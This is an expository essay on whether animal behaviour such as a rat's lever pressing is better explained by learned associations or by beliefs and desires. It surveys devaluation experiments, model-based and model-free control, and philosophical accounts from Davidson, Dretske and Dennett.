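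- The ravens did less well when the small food was available and they had to wait, and almost perfectly when they could use their choice straight away.

When Lind removed the stimulus values and left only the simple rule, the simulation failed. Taking a tool never gained value, and the simulated ravens took the small food more and more often. So these experiments count against the plain S-R account of the rat and the lever, but not against learned value in general.

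The full model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, and it did worst on a control test that Mulcahy and Call had designed to exclude instrumental conditioning. In this test, two new apes got food for bringing back the right tool, without having to use it. They brought it on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. Lind says that this result is hard to interpret, and that a higher penalty for useless actions would bring the model closer to it. That may be true, but matching the result by adjusting the penalty afterwards wouldn't count as a successful prediction.

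Lind concludes that one "cannot rule out" that associative learning explains both experiments completely. An animal could therefore choose the right tool hours in advance without imagining the future. The experiments don't show that ravens really learn this way, however, because a raven that imagined the future would take the stone too. Lind had no information about what the animals valued beforehand, so he could compare general patterns but not exact scores. He suggests that future experiments give no rewards during the tests, so that the animals can't keep learning.

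The model does not cover all behaviour. Lind excludes experiments on jays and other birds that store food, whose behaviour probably depends on inherited specialisations. In the model, value also moves back only one step per run, so a single meal could not have guided Tolman's rats through fourteen choice points the next day.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "planning". Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond the reach of one's senses, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind points out that his model meets this definition, although it can't simulate any outcome in advance. Anyone who thinks planning requires thinking about the future would probably need a stricter definition.

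### Is the simpler explanation better?

If learning and planning both explain what the ravens did, many behaviourists would say we should prefer learning. They can appeal to Morgan's canon, a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under this rule, we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough.

Thorndike argued that two laws explain all learning: the law of effect, and a law of exercise by which repetition strengthens a connection. He saw no need to add imitation or reasoning as separate forces. Even a baby learning to talk doesn't have to copy anyone, because babies babble anyway and the people around them reward the sounds most like words.

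A simpler mechanism may need a more complicated learning history. In Thorndike's example, a man in church sees other people taking off their hats and takes off his own. To avoid assuming a general tendency to imitate, Thorndike supposes that the man has one habit linking the sight of bare heads to the thought of his hat being off, and another linking that thought to removing it. Each habit needs its own past training. A tendency to imitate would explain the behaviour in one step, along with many other things that people copy.

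Morgan warned that the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the true one. His canon is a rule against assuming higher mental faculties too readily, but it doesn't limit how many past experiences we may assume instead.

Some learning histories are less speculative than others. In the ape and raven experiments, the researchers reported much of the animals' training, so Lind could base his simulation on it. He still had to assume some everyday skills, such as holding objects and moving between rooms. The raven study also didn't report exactly how many unrewarded experiences the birds had with the useless objects, so he assumed five. The objection is much more serious when nobody knows the history, because a behaviourist can then make up past experiences as freely as Bennett's careless observer makes up beliefs and desires.

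### Explaining and explaining away

Daniel Dennett accuses Skinner of this in *Skinner Skinned* (1978; also in his collection *Brainstorms*, 1981). But he first gives Skinner a better argument than he thinks Skinner ever made. Suppose Tom takes the uptown bus because he wants to go to Macy's and believes Macy's is uptown. This explains what Tom did only if he is rational enough to act on that desire and belief together. Psychology is supposed to explain how people come to be rational, so it can't stop at explanations that assume they already are.

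Dennett accepts this argument but doesn't think it makes the explanation of Tom's bus ride false. Geneticists made good use of the idea of a gene for years before they knew what a gene was. Psychologists can use the idea of a belief in the same way, provided someone eventually describes a mechanism that does what beliefs do.

Dennett also finds Skinner inconsistent. In some passages Skinner translates the language of belief, so that building a belief means making an action more likely by reinforcing it. In others he says that we change the probability of an action, not a preference or a need. Only the second position conflicts with intentional explanation, and Dennett thinks Skinner asserts it without argument.

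A mechanical explanation sometimes shows that we credited an animal with more understanding than it has. Dennett's example is the *Sphex* wasp, which drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, checks inside, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. One observer got this result forty times in a row. Skinner made a similar point with pigeons. He would have students watch a pigeon learn to turn in a clockwise circle, and when they said that it expected or hoped for food, he would point out that they had not observed any expectation or hope.

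Dennett argues that the simplicity of these explanations makes the wasp and the pigeon seem less intelligent. If Skinner had needed hundreds of pages about complicated inner mechanisms to explain the pigeon's turning, his students could reasonably have decided that the pigeon was rather clever. Similarly, an engineer can explain how a chess computer finds good moves by describing every switch in it, but that explanation doesn't show that the computer never finds good moves.

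New behaviour is harder for Skinner to explain. The first time a robber demands your wallet, you might hand it over even though nobody has ever reinforced you for doing so. If people have threatened you before, the response that worked was probably an apology. Skinner has to say that the robbery resembles some earlier situation in which a similar response was reinforced, but he can't say which situation or how it was similar. Dennett compares this to saying that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

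Many different histories could have led you to hand a robber your wallet. Dennett thinks what they have in common is that they all taught you, roughly, that you should do what a dangerous person wants. If there is no other way to say which histories count, the learned-response explanation depends on the intentional one. Dennett says he would accept Skinner's explanation if people gave up their wallets only after training, and kept doing it even when the robber had shown that his gun was empty.

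Behaviourists can partly explain why someone who has never been robbed before would obey a robber. Learning carries over to new situations, and sometimes the earlier learning is on record. Thorndike found that cats that had clawed their way out of one box were more likely to claw, and less likely to squeeze at gaps, when he put them in a different one. People also learn from warnings and instructions, and Skinner holds that this lets them benefit from what others have learned. You could therefore have learned to obey threatening orders long before you met a robber. But you have also learned to apologise, and the behaviourist still needs a way to predict which lesson will carry over.

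The philosopher Ullin Place (1981) defends Skinner on different grounds in *Skinner's Verbal Behavior I*, arguing that intentional explanations of how people learn language are circular. They assume a rational connection between what a learner does and what others say to the learner, but a learner who could make that connection would already have the skills being explained. Place concludes that a theory of language needs a vocabulary without intentional terms, and he considers Skinner's the most developed one available.

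This is a good reason to want a learned-response explanation of language, whether or not Skinner's own is correct. Dennett would agree with much of this reasoning. In another essay in *Brainstorms*, he argues that every adequate psychology must contain some version of the law of effect, because it can explain intelligence without assuming any. But he doesn't think a successful learned-response explanation would show that Tom never wanted to go to Macy's.

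## Two kinds of control in one animal

Since the early 1980s, many researchers on animal learning have accepted both explanations of why the rat presses the lever, and have run experiments to find out when each applies. On this partition view, some presses are goal-directed actions, which change if the sugar loses its value or no longer depends on pressing. Others are habits, which the lever triggers whether or not the rat still wants sugar.

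### A test for belief and a test for desire

In 1990, Heyes and Dickinson proposed two criteria, one for the belief that an action causes a certain outcome and one for the desire for that outcome. An experimenter can test whether an animal meets them by changing what it has reason to believe or want and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

The usual test for the belief is contingency degradation. Suppose that sugar arrives in one out of every twenty seconds in which the rat presses, and never at other times. The experimenter then makes sugar arrive just as often when the rat isn't pressing. Pressing now gains the rat nothing, so if it was pressing because it believed that this produced sugar, it should slow down. A simple S-R theory predicts less of a change, because sugar still follows some of the presses and should keep strengthening them. (An S-R theorist could reply that the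 free sugar also strengthens whatever else the rat is doing at the time, such as sitting by the bowl.)

The test for the desire is outcome devaluation. An action has to pass both tests. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that Pavlovian responses are insensitive to whether the response causes the outcome, but often change when the outcome loses value. A pigeon that has lost its appetite may peck less at a signal for food, even if it never pecked to get food. With only the devaluation test, we could easily mistake the pecking for an action driven by desire.

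### Putting a rat off its food

Adams and Dickinson published the classic devaluation experiments in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received a second type whether or not they pressed.

The researchers then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that they would dislike one of the foods. Some rats became ill after eating the food they had worked for, and the others after eating the free food. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it produced no food. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

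The difference depended on which food the illness had followed. All the rats had been ill and had eaten both foods, so neither illness alone nor a general loss of appetite explains it.

The most important feature of the design is that the final test delivered no food, so the rats never experienced a bad result from pressing. If a press had produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, any theory would predict less pressing, including Thorndike's, because the discomfort would have weakened the link between lever and press. Instead, the rats had learned at the lever that pressing brought this food, and separately that the food was bad. To press less, they had to combine the two, which a bare S-R link cannot explain because it contains no information about the food.

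In 1982 Adams showed that this result depends on how much practice the rats have had. He let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500 before he devalued the food. In the test, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than rats that still liked the food, as before, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much.

The standard interpretation is that both types of learning happen from the start. The R-O association controls the first presses, but each reward also strengthens the S-R association until it is strong enough to take over. On this view, the rat with 500 rewards still knows that pressing brings food and still dislikes the food, but neither fact affects what it does when it sees the lever.

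Balleine and Dezfouli have a serious worry about this inference. Researchers call lever pressing a habit when they find no difference between rats that have gone off the food and rats that haven't, but that result can have many causes. The rat might be confused, have forgotten which food the lever produced, or have trouble combining what it believes with what it wants. Its behaviour would then look habitual although it came from a goal-directed process that was working badly.

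Better evidence comes from damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* (Khamassi and Humphries, 2012) reviews experiments on rats with damage to different parts of it. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer upper part, did not form habits and kept adjusting to changes in the outcome despite long training. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the midline, behaved as if by habit from the start.

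The same worry applies to the second result, because brain damage could easily make a rat forgetful. The first result is much harder to explain this way. If heavily trained rats ignored the value of food only because they were confused, destroying part of the brain would be unlikely to make them less confused. The result makes more sense if the damage removed something that had been driving the presses.

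Even a well-established habit doesn't last long once it has bad results. Balleine and Dezfouli note that if each lever press delivers the devalued food, heavily trained rats stop pressing about as quickly as rats with less training. They are insensitive to the outcome only while they have no new experience of it.

### Finding out what you want

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found that even lightly trained rats sometimes keep pressing a lever for a food they no longer like. In experiments published in 1991, rats learned to press for a sugar solution in a single session and were made ill right after it. In the test, these rats pressed as much as rats that still liked the sugar. But they pressed less if they were given the solution again before the test, away from the lever.

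The illness had apparently changed how the rat would react to the sugar, but not yet how much the rat wanted it. Similarly, a person who once got food poisoning after eating a dish may happily order it again and discover only at the first mouthful that they can't stand it.

This can be reconciled with the 1981 result, in which rats that had gone off their food pressed less straight away, because Adams and Dickinson had paired the food with illness several times. After the first illness, the rats tasted the food again at the next pairing, so they found out that they disliked it before they returned to the lever. Rats that were ill only once had no chance to find this out beforehand.

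The heavily trained rats in Adams's experiment kept pressing even though they, too, had tasted the devalued food several times. So a rat may keep pressing for bad food either because its desire is out of date or because its desire no longer affects what it does. Tasting the food again corrects the first problem but not the second.

Rats apparently also have to learn how hunger affects the value of a food by eating it while hungry. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment, published by Balleine in 1992, in which well-fed rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food, either protein pellets or a starchy solution. When he later made some of them hungry and tested them without food, they pressed no more than the well-fed rats. Rats that had already eaten the new food while hungry did press more when hungry.

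Similarly, in experiments by Dickinson and Gerard Dawson, a shift from hunger to thirst changed what rats worked for only if they had previously consumed both a sugar solution and dry pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson note that a researcher who expected thirsty rats to work harder for the solution than for the pellets, but saw no change when hungry rats became thirsty, might wrongly conclude that the rats had no desires.

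Heyes and Dickinson conclude from this that a failed test can mean the experimenter changed the wrong thing. This makes the desire criterion harder to apply than it first appears, since we can't assume that making an animal hungry or sick changes its desires. But this difficulty is limited, because the proposed explanation can itself be tested. If the rat's desire is out of date, tasting the food should be enough to change how it presses the lever, without further practice.

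### Stored values and forward calculation

The error-correcting rule for learning from reward helps to explain these results. After ten rewards, each worth 1, the stored value of pressing had reached about 0.89. Suppose the rat now becomes ill and tastes the sugar again, so that the sugar is worth 0 to it. The stored value is still 0.89, because the rule changes it only after a press and the rat hasn't pressed since.

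A forward calculation works differently. It needs two pieces of information: how likely a press is to produce sugar, and how much the sugar is worth now. If every press produces sugar, then

value of pressing = chance of sugar × present worth of sugar

Before the illness, the calculation gives 1 × 1 = 1. Once the rat has tasted the sugar again after the illness, it gives 1 × 0 = 0, and the rat has no reason to press. If the rat has been ill but has not tasted the sugar since, its information about the sugar is out of date, so the calculation still gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the rat presses, as Balleine and Dickinson found.

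The stored value does fall during a test without sugar. Each unrewarded press lowers it by a fifth, so five presses reduce it from 0.89 to 0.29. But it falls in the same way for a rat that still likes sugar, so the rule predicts that both rats will gradually press less, with no difference between them. This matches the rats with 500 rewards but not those with 100. The values in Lind's model of planning would be equally out of date, since they too change only when the animal experiences the steps that lead to the food.

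A similar calculation covers contingency degradation. If the chance of sugar is 0.05 with a press and 0 without one, pressing is worth 0.05 more than doing nothing. If the experimenter raises the chance without a press to 0.05, the advantage disappears, although some presses still produce sugar.

Researchers who study learning algorithms call choosing by stored values model-free control, and choosing by working out the consequences of actions model-based control, because it requires a model of the world. Khamassi and Humphries explain that such a model contains the situations an animal can be in and which actions lead from one to another. The animal can use it to follow possible sequences of actions to their likely results and then choose one. A model-free animal only looks up stored values and corrects them, so it doesn't need to represent any of this.

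With a model of the maze, Tolman's rats would have needed just one meal at the end to guide them all the way through it, because they only had to update the value of the end. But planning with a model takes much more work than looking up a stored value at each turn. The maze had fourteen choice points with two options each, which allow 16,384 sequences of turns, though a sensible planner would not need to examine them all.

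Khamassi and Humphries argue that whether an animal heads for a place or always turns left doesn't show whether it is using a model. That depends on how the animal uses information, not on whether the information is about places or turns. After extensive training, animals that have learned to go to a certain place may keep going there when the goal has moved, as if they weren't consulting a map. So Tolman's place learners could have been acting out of habit by the end of their training, and a test like devaluation would be needed to find out.

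In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain does both types of computation and follows whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the stored values are unreliable because they rest on little experience, whereas a model can get more out of the same few events. With practice the stored values become dependable. The forward calculation improves too, but each step can still go wrong. Eventually the stored value becomes the better guide, so a rat should respond to devaluation after 100 rewards but not after 500.

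The same idea may explain why animals sometimes perform the first action in a sequence for a food they no longer want, but leave out the second. For example, a rat might press the lever but not go to the food tray. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, so the forward calculation is short and fairly certain. Pressing the lever is further from the food, so the stored value is more likely to control that action.

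This is a good explanation of when habits should form, but Balleine and Dezfouli say it is unknown whether anything in the brain decides between the two systems in this way. They also think speed alone may explain some of the results. If a habit is faster than a calculation, the rat can finish a press before it has worked out that it doesn't want the food.

Other researchers doubt that there are two types of computation. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, argue that reflexes, habits and goal-directed actions all come from a single process that reduces the gap between what an animal predicts and what it senses. On their account, goal-directed behaviour involves more levels of prediction and predictions further into the future. If they are right, the experimental results still hold, since some presses would still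 depend on the food's current value and others would not, but the division would be between more and less elaborate versions of one process.

Model-based control would satisfy both of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria. The estimate that pressing produces sugar serves as the belief, and the current value of the sugar serves as the desire. But the example above required only multiplying two numbers, so anyone who thinks beliefs and desires involve more than this will need a further criterion.

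### Food that retreats

One test of the belief criterion is an omission schedule, in which the animal loses the food if it responds. If the animal responds because it believes that responding brings food, it should learn to stop.

Wayne Hershberger tested chicks with a food bowl that moved when they did. When a chick walked towards the bowl, it moved away twice as fast, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed it. The chicks could therefore eat by walking away from the bowl, but they mostly kept chasing it. The pigeon likewise kept pecking even though pecking cancelled its food.

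Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that such results don't show that the animals lack the relevant belief. Hershberger's chicks still reached the food about 30 per cent of the time, which may have been enough to maintain a belief that approaching food is the way to get it. People also keep beliefs that work only some of the time. On this view, the chicks didn't retreat often enough to discover that retreating worked better.

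Heyes and Dickinson reply that occasional success could explain steady pecking at a moderate rate, but not the pigeon's cycles. This bird returned to pecking even after holding back, the better method, had brought it food. They add that the cycle will often continue indefinitely. This is a strong reply, although they print the record of only one pigeon.

Allen and Bekoff also made a more general objection, based on W. V. Quine's point that no hypothesis can be tested on its own. If an animal fails a test for a certain belief, we can always continue to attribute the belief to it by changing another assumption, such as what else the animal wants. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and say they never claimed that a single experiment could settle the matter. They offer their criteria as a practical guide.

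Another objection was that the criteria take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. A chick will never meet a retreating food bowl outside a laboratory, so it may seem unfair to judge its mind by how it responds to one. Heyes and Dickinson think the test has to be artificial. In the wild, walking towards food brings a chick closer to it, so a chick that understood this would behave the same way as one that was simply drawn to food. Natural selection can make behaviour suit an animal's circumstances without the animal reasoning about them, and only unusual circumstances reveal whether it has.

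Finally, Allen and Bekoff doubted that mental states must produce behaviour through a rational combination of belief and desire. A predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a "cognitive map", and these could be about prey or places even if the behaviour they cause fails both criteria. Heyes and Dickinson don't deny that this is possible, but they ask how we would know that the map means anything *to the bee*, as opposed to the person studying it, unless it guides the bee in ways that make sense given what it represents.

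This reply makes a good case about evidence, but it doesn't show that an animal which fails the tests has no mental states, and it leaves open whether other behaviour might also provide evidence. Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, suggests treating philosophical definitions in this area as starting points. Chemists once identified gold by its colour, density and hardness, and revised the category when they understood atoms. If they had made those features the definition of gold, they would have prejudged what they were trying to find out. The two criteria could likewise serve as a first way of sorting behaviour, which later research might correct.

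### Goals built from associations

Passing both tests shows that a rat's pressing depends on what it has learned about the outcome, but it doesn't show what type of learning this was. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue that associative theories can capture the belief-desire psychology of human decisions if they include associations with outcomes.

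Goal-directed action could work in two ways. In an outcome-response account, thinking of a goal calls to mind the action that previously achieved it, so thinking of sugar leads the animal to press a lever. In a response-outcome account, the animal first thinks of a possible action, then recalls its consequence and evaluates it.

The outcome-response link alone can't explain devaluation, because thinking of sugar would make a rat press even if sugar now disgusted it. De Wit and Dickinson therefore give this link a large role in priming responses, and use the response-outcome link to explain how animals choose according to their present needs and desires. Their associative-cybernetic model combines the two.

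Balleine and Dezfouli describe a version of this model that we can apply to the lever:

1. The sight of the lever activates the pressing response through an S-R association, but too weakly to produce a press.
2. It also activates a representation of pressing, which is associated with a representation of sugar.
3. The representation of sugar activates an evaluation of it.
4. If the evaluation is good, it sends back a signal that adds to the weak activation from the first step, and the rat presses. If it is bad, the signal blocks the press.

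If practice makes the S-R association strong enough to produce a press without help from this signal, the press becomes a habit.

An experiment with two actions supports the idea that stimuli and goals play different roles in controlling behaviour. Rats learned to perform one action for one food and then another action for a different food, always in alternation. The researchers then stopped rewarding either action and, after the rats had given up both, gave them some of the first food for free. The rats responded by performing the second action, which had always followed that food in training. If the food had reminded them of a goal, they should have returned to the first action, which used to produce it.

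Putting the rats off the free food didn't change this, so the food was working as a stimulus. But in a similar experiment, putting rats off the food that the selected action produced made them perform it less vigorously. Balleine and Dezfouli conclude that something like an S-R process selects the action, while the value of its outcome controls whether and how strongly the animal carries it out. If so, it is too simple to classify every press as either goal-directed or stimulus-driven, since even a goal-directed press may begin with a stimulus.

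Butterfill argues that associations can't explain why a rat goes on pressing for sugar after being ill. He reasons that an associationist must expect animals to avoid actions associated with bad outcomes. The rat associates pressing with sugar and is now averse to sugar, so on this view it should press very little. Instead, it presses as vigorously as a rat that likes sugar, and stops only after it encounters the sugar again. Butterfill concludes that the best available explanation is that the rat is acting for a purpose: it wants the sugar and doesn't yet know that it dislikes it.

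A plain S-R theory can explain why a rat keeps pressing the lever however it now feels about sugar, because on that theory the lever simply triggers the press. In Butterfill's simplified version of the experiment, the theory can also explain why the rat stops, because pressing delivers the sugar and the unpleasant experience could weaken the link between lever and press. The actual experiments are better evidence against S-R theory than his version, since the rats tasted the sugar away from the lever and then pressed less without getting any more sugar.

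The associative-cybernetic model can explain this too. The illness creates an association between the taste of sugar and feeling sick, but this association has no effect until the rat tastes sugar again. Until then, pressing depends on the evaluation the rat formed when sugar was still pleasant, so it presses vigorously. When it drinks again, the taste disgusts it, the evaluation changes, and it presses less. Butterfill considers this kind of delayed aversion but objects that it wouldn't explain why the rat presses so much in the meantime. The old evaluation explains that, and an associationist doesn't have to claim that the aversion acts on pressing directly.

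Butterfill allows in a note that a more sophisticated associative theory might explain the rat's behaviour, and says that Dickinson and Balleine allowed for this too. So the behaviour rules out stimulus-response explanations, but not associative explanations in general.

His other conclusion is much better supported. The experiments show that a rat can work to get something it would dislike, which is a good reason to distinguish its desire from its aversion. But he treats control by associations as the opposite of purposive action, whereas in this model the rat's purpose consists of associations.

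## Both explanations true of the same act

If a rat's desire for sugar consists of associations, then the same lever press can have both an intentional explanation and one based on what the rat has learned. Philosophers have defended several versions of the view that these explanations are compatible, mostly without a particular theory of learning in mind.

Ayers defends an easy version of this view, in which the two explanations answer different questions, one about what the rat is after and the other about how it came to press levers. The questions do differ, but an answer of the right kind can still be false. If the lever now makes the rat press it whether or not the rat wants sugar, then "it wants sugar" is the wrong answer to the first question. So anyone who thinks both explanations are true needs to say what makes an intentional explanation true.

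### Are reasons causes?

In the 1950s, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein agreed that a reason makes an action intelligible without being its cause (Queloz 2017, *Two Orders of Things*). If they were right, a causal explanation of an act by past reward couldn't conflict with an explanation by intention.

Abraham Melden argued that reasons can't be causes. Philosophers generally accepted that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, but a reason is logically connected to the action it is a reason for. For example, nobody can say what the desire to turn on the light is without mentioning turning on the light.

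Davidson replied in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that this confuses events with descriptions of them. Suppose a short circuit started a fire. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the short circuit and the fire are still two events, and the first caused the second.

Davidson also argued that reasons must be causes. Suppose Joan goes to the kitchen, wanting both a glass of wine and to get away from a dull guest. Either desire would make sense of what she did, but she may have gone only for the wine. Davidson thought this could be true only if the desire for wine caused her to go and the other desire didn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* presents this as his main argument for treating explanation by reasons as causal.

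The same distinction applies to the rat, if we set aside Davidson's doubts about whether animals have beliefs. A heavily trained rat that still likes its food has a good reason to press the lever. But if it would press just as much after it stopped liking the food, this reason is probably not why it presses. Davidson's view therefore doesn't make both explanations true of every press, because an intentional explanation can make sense of a press and still be false.

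Scott Sehon thinks we can pick out Joan's actual reason without mentioning causes. We can ask whether she would still have gone to the kitchen if the wine had been somewhere else. If not, she went for the wine, and Sehon holds that what she would have done depends on her purposes, not on what caused her to move. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, accepts that replies like this meet Davidson's challenge, but offers a different argument for Davidson's conclusion. He argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if their reasons had no causal influence on what they did.

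In *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, Stoutland objects that Sehon makes everything a means to a goal. If you wave because a friend waved at you, you may not be trying to achieve anything. Stoutland thinks explanations by reasons are often causal, though in a wider sense that doesn't require general laws.

In the devaluation test, researchers ask much the same question about the rat as Sehon asks about Joan, so passing it doesn't by itself show that the rat's desire is a cause. The striatum experiments are harder to reconcile with Sehon's view. If damaging one part of the brain makes a rat's pressing depend on what it wants, and damaging another part removes that dependence, the dependence looks causal.

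In *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, Alvarez (2013) separates the claim that explanations by reasons are causal from the claim that the reasons themselves are mental states that cause actions. Davidson's followers often make both claims together. Suppose you water your plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. According to Alvarez, your reason is a fact about water, although you couldn't act on it unless you were aware of it. The rat's reason for pressing might likewise be the fact that pressing produces sugar. This account works less well when an agent is mistaken. If the experimenter has disconnected the lever, there is no such fact, and we can explain the press only by saying that the rat *takes* pressing to produce sugar.

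In later work, Davidson argued that no strict laws connect mental events with physical events, or with one another. When we work out what someone believes and wants, we try to interpret them as rational, and we would give up any generalisation about their mind that conflicted with this. But he also thought that wherever one event causes another, some law covers them. He concluded that each mental event is also a physical event, and that the law applies to it under its physical description. Joan's desire for wine would then be an event in her brain.

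This lets Davidson say that the desire caused her to move, without claiming that psychology reduces to neuroscience. But it suggests that the desire moved her because of its physical features, and that it made no difference that the desire was *for wine*. It also doesn't explain how a history of reward could contribute to a reason.

### Dretske's two kinds of cause

Fred Dretske tried to solve both problems in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His solution depends on a distinction that *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates with a garage door. You are at a friend's house on a warm day when his garage door opens. The heat has bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which has closed a circuit and started the motor. The heat is the triggering cause, and explains why the door opened when it did.

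You would probably still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Someone may have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke. Whatever led to the wiring is the structuring cause, which explains why the thermostat's bent strip opens the door rather than, say, ringing the doorbell. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

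For Dretske, behaviour is a process in which an inner state of an animal causes a movement. If an experimenter pushes a rat's paw down on a lever, the paw moves but the rat hasn't done anything. When the rat presses the lever itself, we can ask what set the process off, and also why this inner state causes this movement.

Suppose that pressing the lever produces food only when a light is on. Before training, the light already puts the rat's brain into a certain state, which Dretske would call C, but C doesn't make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press while the light is on, and food arrives. After this has happened repeatedly, C causes the rat to press. A brain state produced by noise in the corridor doesn't come to cause pressing, because the food never depended on the noise. So C came to cause pressing *because* it indicated that the light was on.

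Dretske says that one thing indicates another when it reliably goes with it, as an unusually wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of vigorous growth. To represent something is to have the *function* of indicating it, and a thing can fail to perform its function. C acquires this function when it gains control of the rat's pressing because of what it indicates, and Dretske then counts it as a simple belief that the light is on. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that the rat's basic desire for food is its tendency to form such links when a movement brings food.

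On this account, the history of reward is part of what makes the intentional explanation true. A physiologist could describe every step from the light to the movement of the paw without contradicting the intentional explanation, because the description would explain only what triggered the press.

Lockery and Stich find some biological support for the account in the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a spout on its back. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to touch on the siphon. If researchers repeatedly pair activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, its connection to the motor neuron strengthens, while an unpaired neuron's does not. So learning can select one inner state out of many because of what that state indicates.

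If this is enough for a belief, a sea slug can believe that something is touching its siphon. This kind of belief also can't pass Heyes and Dickinson's tests. In the simple rat example, C represents the light, but nothing represents the fact that pressing brings food. A rat that presses out of habit could have C too. Dretske says a belief leads to behaviour only when the animal is in the right motivational state, which may exclude some habits, but the reward history alone doesn't separate habits from goal-directed actions.

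It is also unclear what C represents. Monarch butterflies taste foul because of a substance they get from milkweed, and viceroys are harmless butterflies that look like monarchs. Suppose a bird has learned from several foul monarchs to avoid anything that looks like one. The state that makes it do so, C, indicates foul monarchs, but it also indicates monarchs in general, and butterflies that are either monarchs or viceroys. Dretske answers that C represents whatever explains how it came to control the bird's behaviour, which here is presumably foul monarchs.

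Lockery and Stich apply this answer to a rat that gets food for only some of the presses it makes while the light is on. The state C would then represent only the flashes of light during which pressing brought food. But the rat can't tell these from the others and presses during all of them, so it seems better to say that C represents the light. By the same reasoning, the bird's state should represent viceroys as well as monarchs, because both trigger it. But if a state represents everything that triggers it, the bird can never be wrong about butterflies.

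Human beliefs can be false, and they are also much more specific. Oedipus believed it would be good to marry Jocasta but didn't believe it would be good to marry his mother, although she was the same woman. Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's theory is a useful way to explain animal learning but a poor model of human belief. This seems fair, and it means an explanation of the rat's press in Dretske's terms is intentional only in a weak sense.

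Ludwig has a more basic objection. C represents the light only once it controls pressing, so the fact that it represents the light can't explain how it came to control pressing. C came to control pressing because it indicated the light during training. Dretske replied that citing what a state represents points us to such earlier facts. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't mention them directly.

Dretske's reply may be enough if we only want both explanations to be true. "The rat believes the light is on" would be a short way of saying that the rat is in a state with a certain history. But the belief would then add nothing to the reward history as a cause of the rat's behaviour.

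A person's beliefs also affect behaviour in more ways than learning could have established one at a time. Ludwig imagines believing that you have insulted him. Depending on his mood and what else he thinks, he might do nothing, hit you, or plan your downfall. If the belief got its content by gaining control over one movement, that history can't explain the other responses. Dretske could say that learning gives an inner state a more flexible role, but the simple account of reward would no longer explain how.

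Another complaint is that Dretske explains the wrong thing, and *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that this complaint is widespread. Dretske shows why a type of state produces a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know how a belief contributes to each particular act. When the rat presses at a particular moment, the triggering cause is that the light came on.

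Dretske's theory is hardest to accept for a creature that has learned nothing. Ludwig thinks that if we were convinced a person had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain what they did by citing reasons, and that this would be obvious if the person were oneself. Dretske has to say that there are no such reasons yet, because no inner state has gained control over behaviour through learning. He would have to say the same of a newborn animal acting entirely on inherited reflexes. That seems acceptable for the animal, but it is hard to believe of someone who could tell you why they had just opened a window.

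### The intentional stance

Dennett's theory doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require any particular history. We could predict what an alarm clock will do by studying its physical parts, but it is much easier to assume that it will work as designed. Dennett calls these the physical stance and the design stance. When we take the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its circumstances, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

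The two explanations are fairly easy to reconcile if saying that a rat wants sugar means that its behaviour fits a certain pattern, because associations built by reward could produce that pattern. But if we assume that the rat is rational, we will predict that it stops pressing a lever for food it no longer likes. This prediction is wrong for a rat that presses out of habit, so how well this assumption works depends partly on the rat's training.

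Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, compares Dennett with the biologist Donald Griffin. Both encouraged researchers to describe animals in terms of beliefs and desires. Heyes thinks Griffin would defend the claim that an animal has a certain belief as true, while Dennett would defend it as useful, though readers often assumed that the two agreed.

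One of Griffin's examples was the caddis fly larva, which builds a protective case from staggered rectangular pieces of leaf. If someone cuts the front off straight, the larva cuts pieces of a different shape and restores the pattern. Griffin took this flexibility as evidence of conscious thought. On Dennett's approach, an intentional description that predicted the repairs would show what information the larva must be able to pick up and use. Researchers in artificial intelligence would then treat the description as a specification and try to work out what mechanism could meet it. The description would not show whether the larva was conscious.

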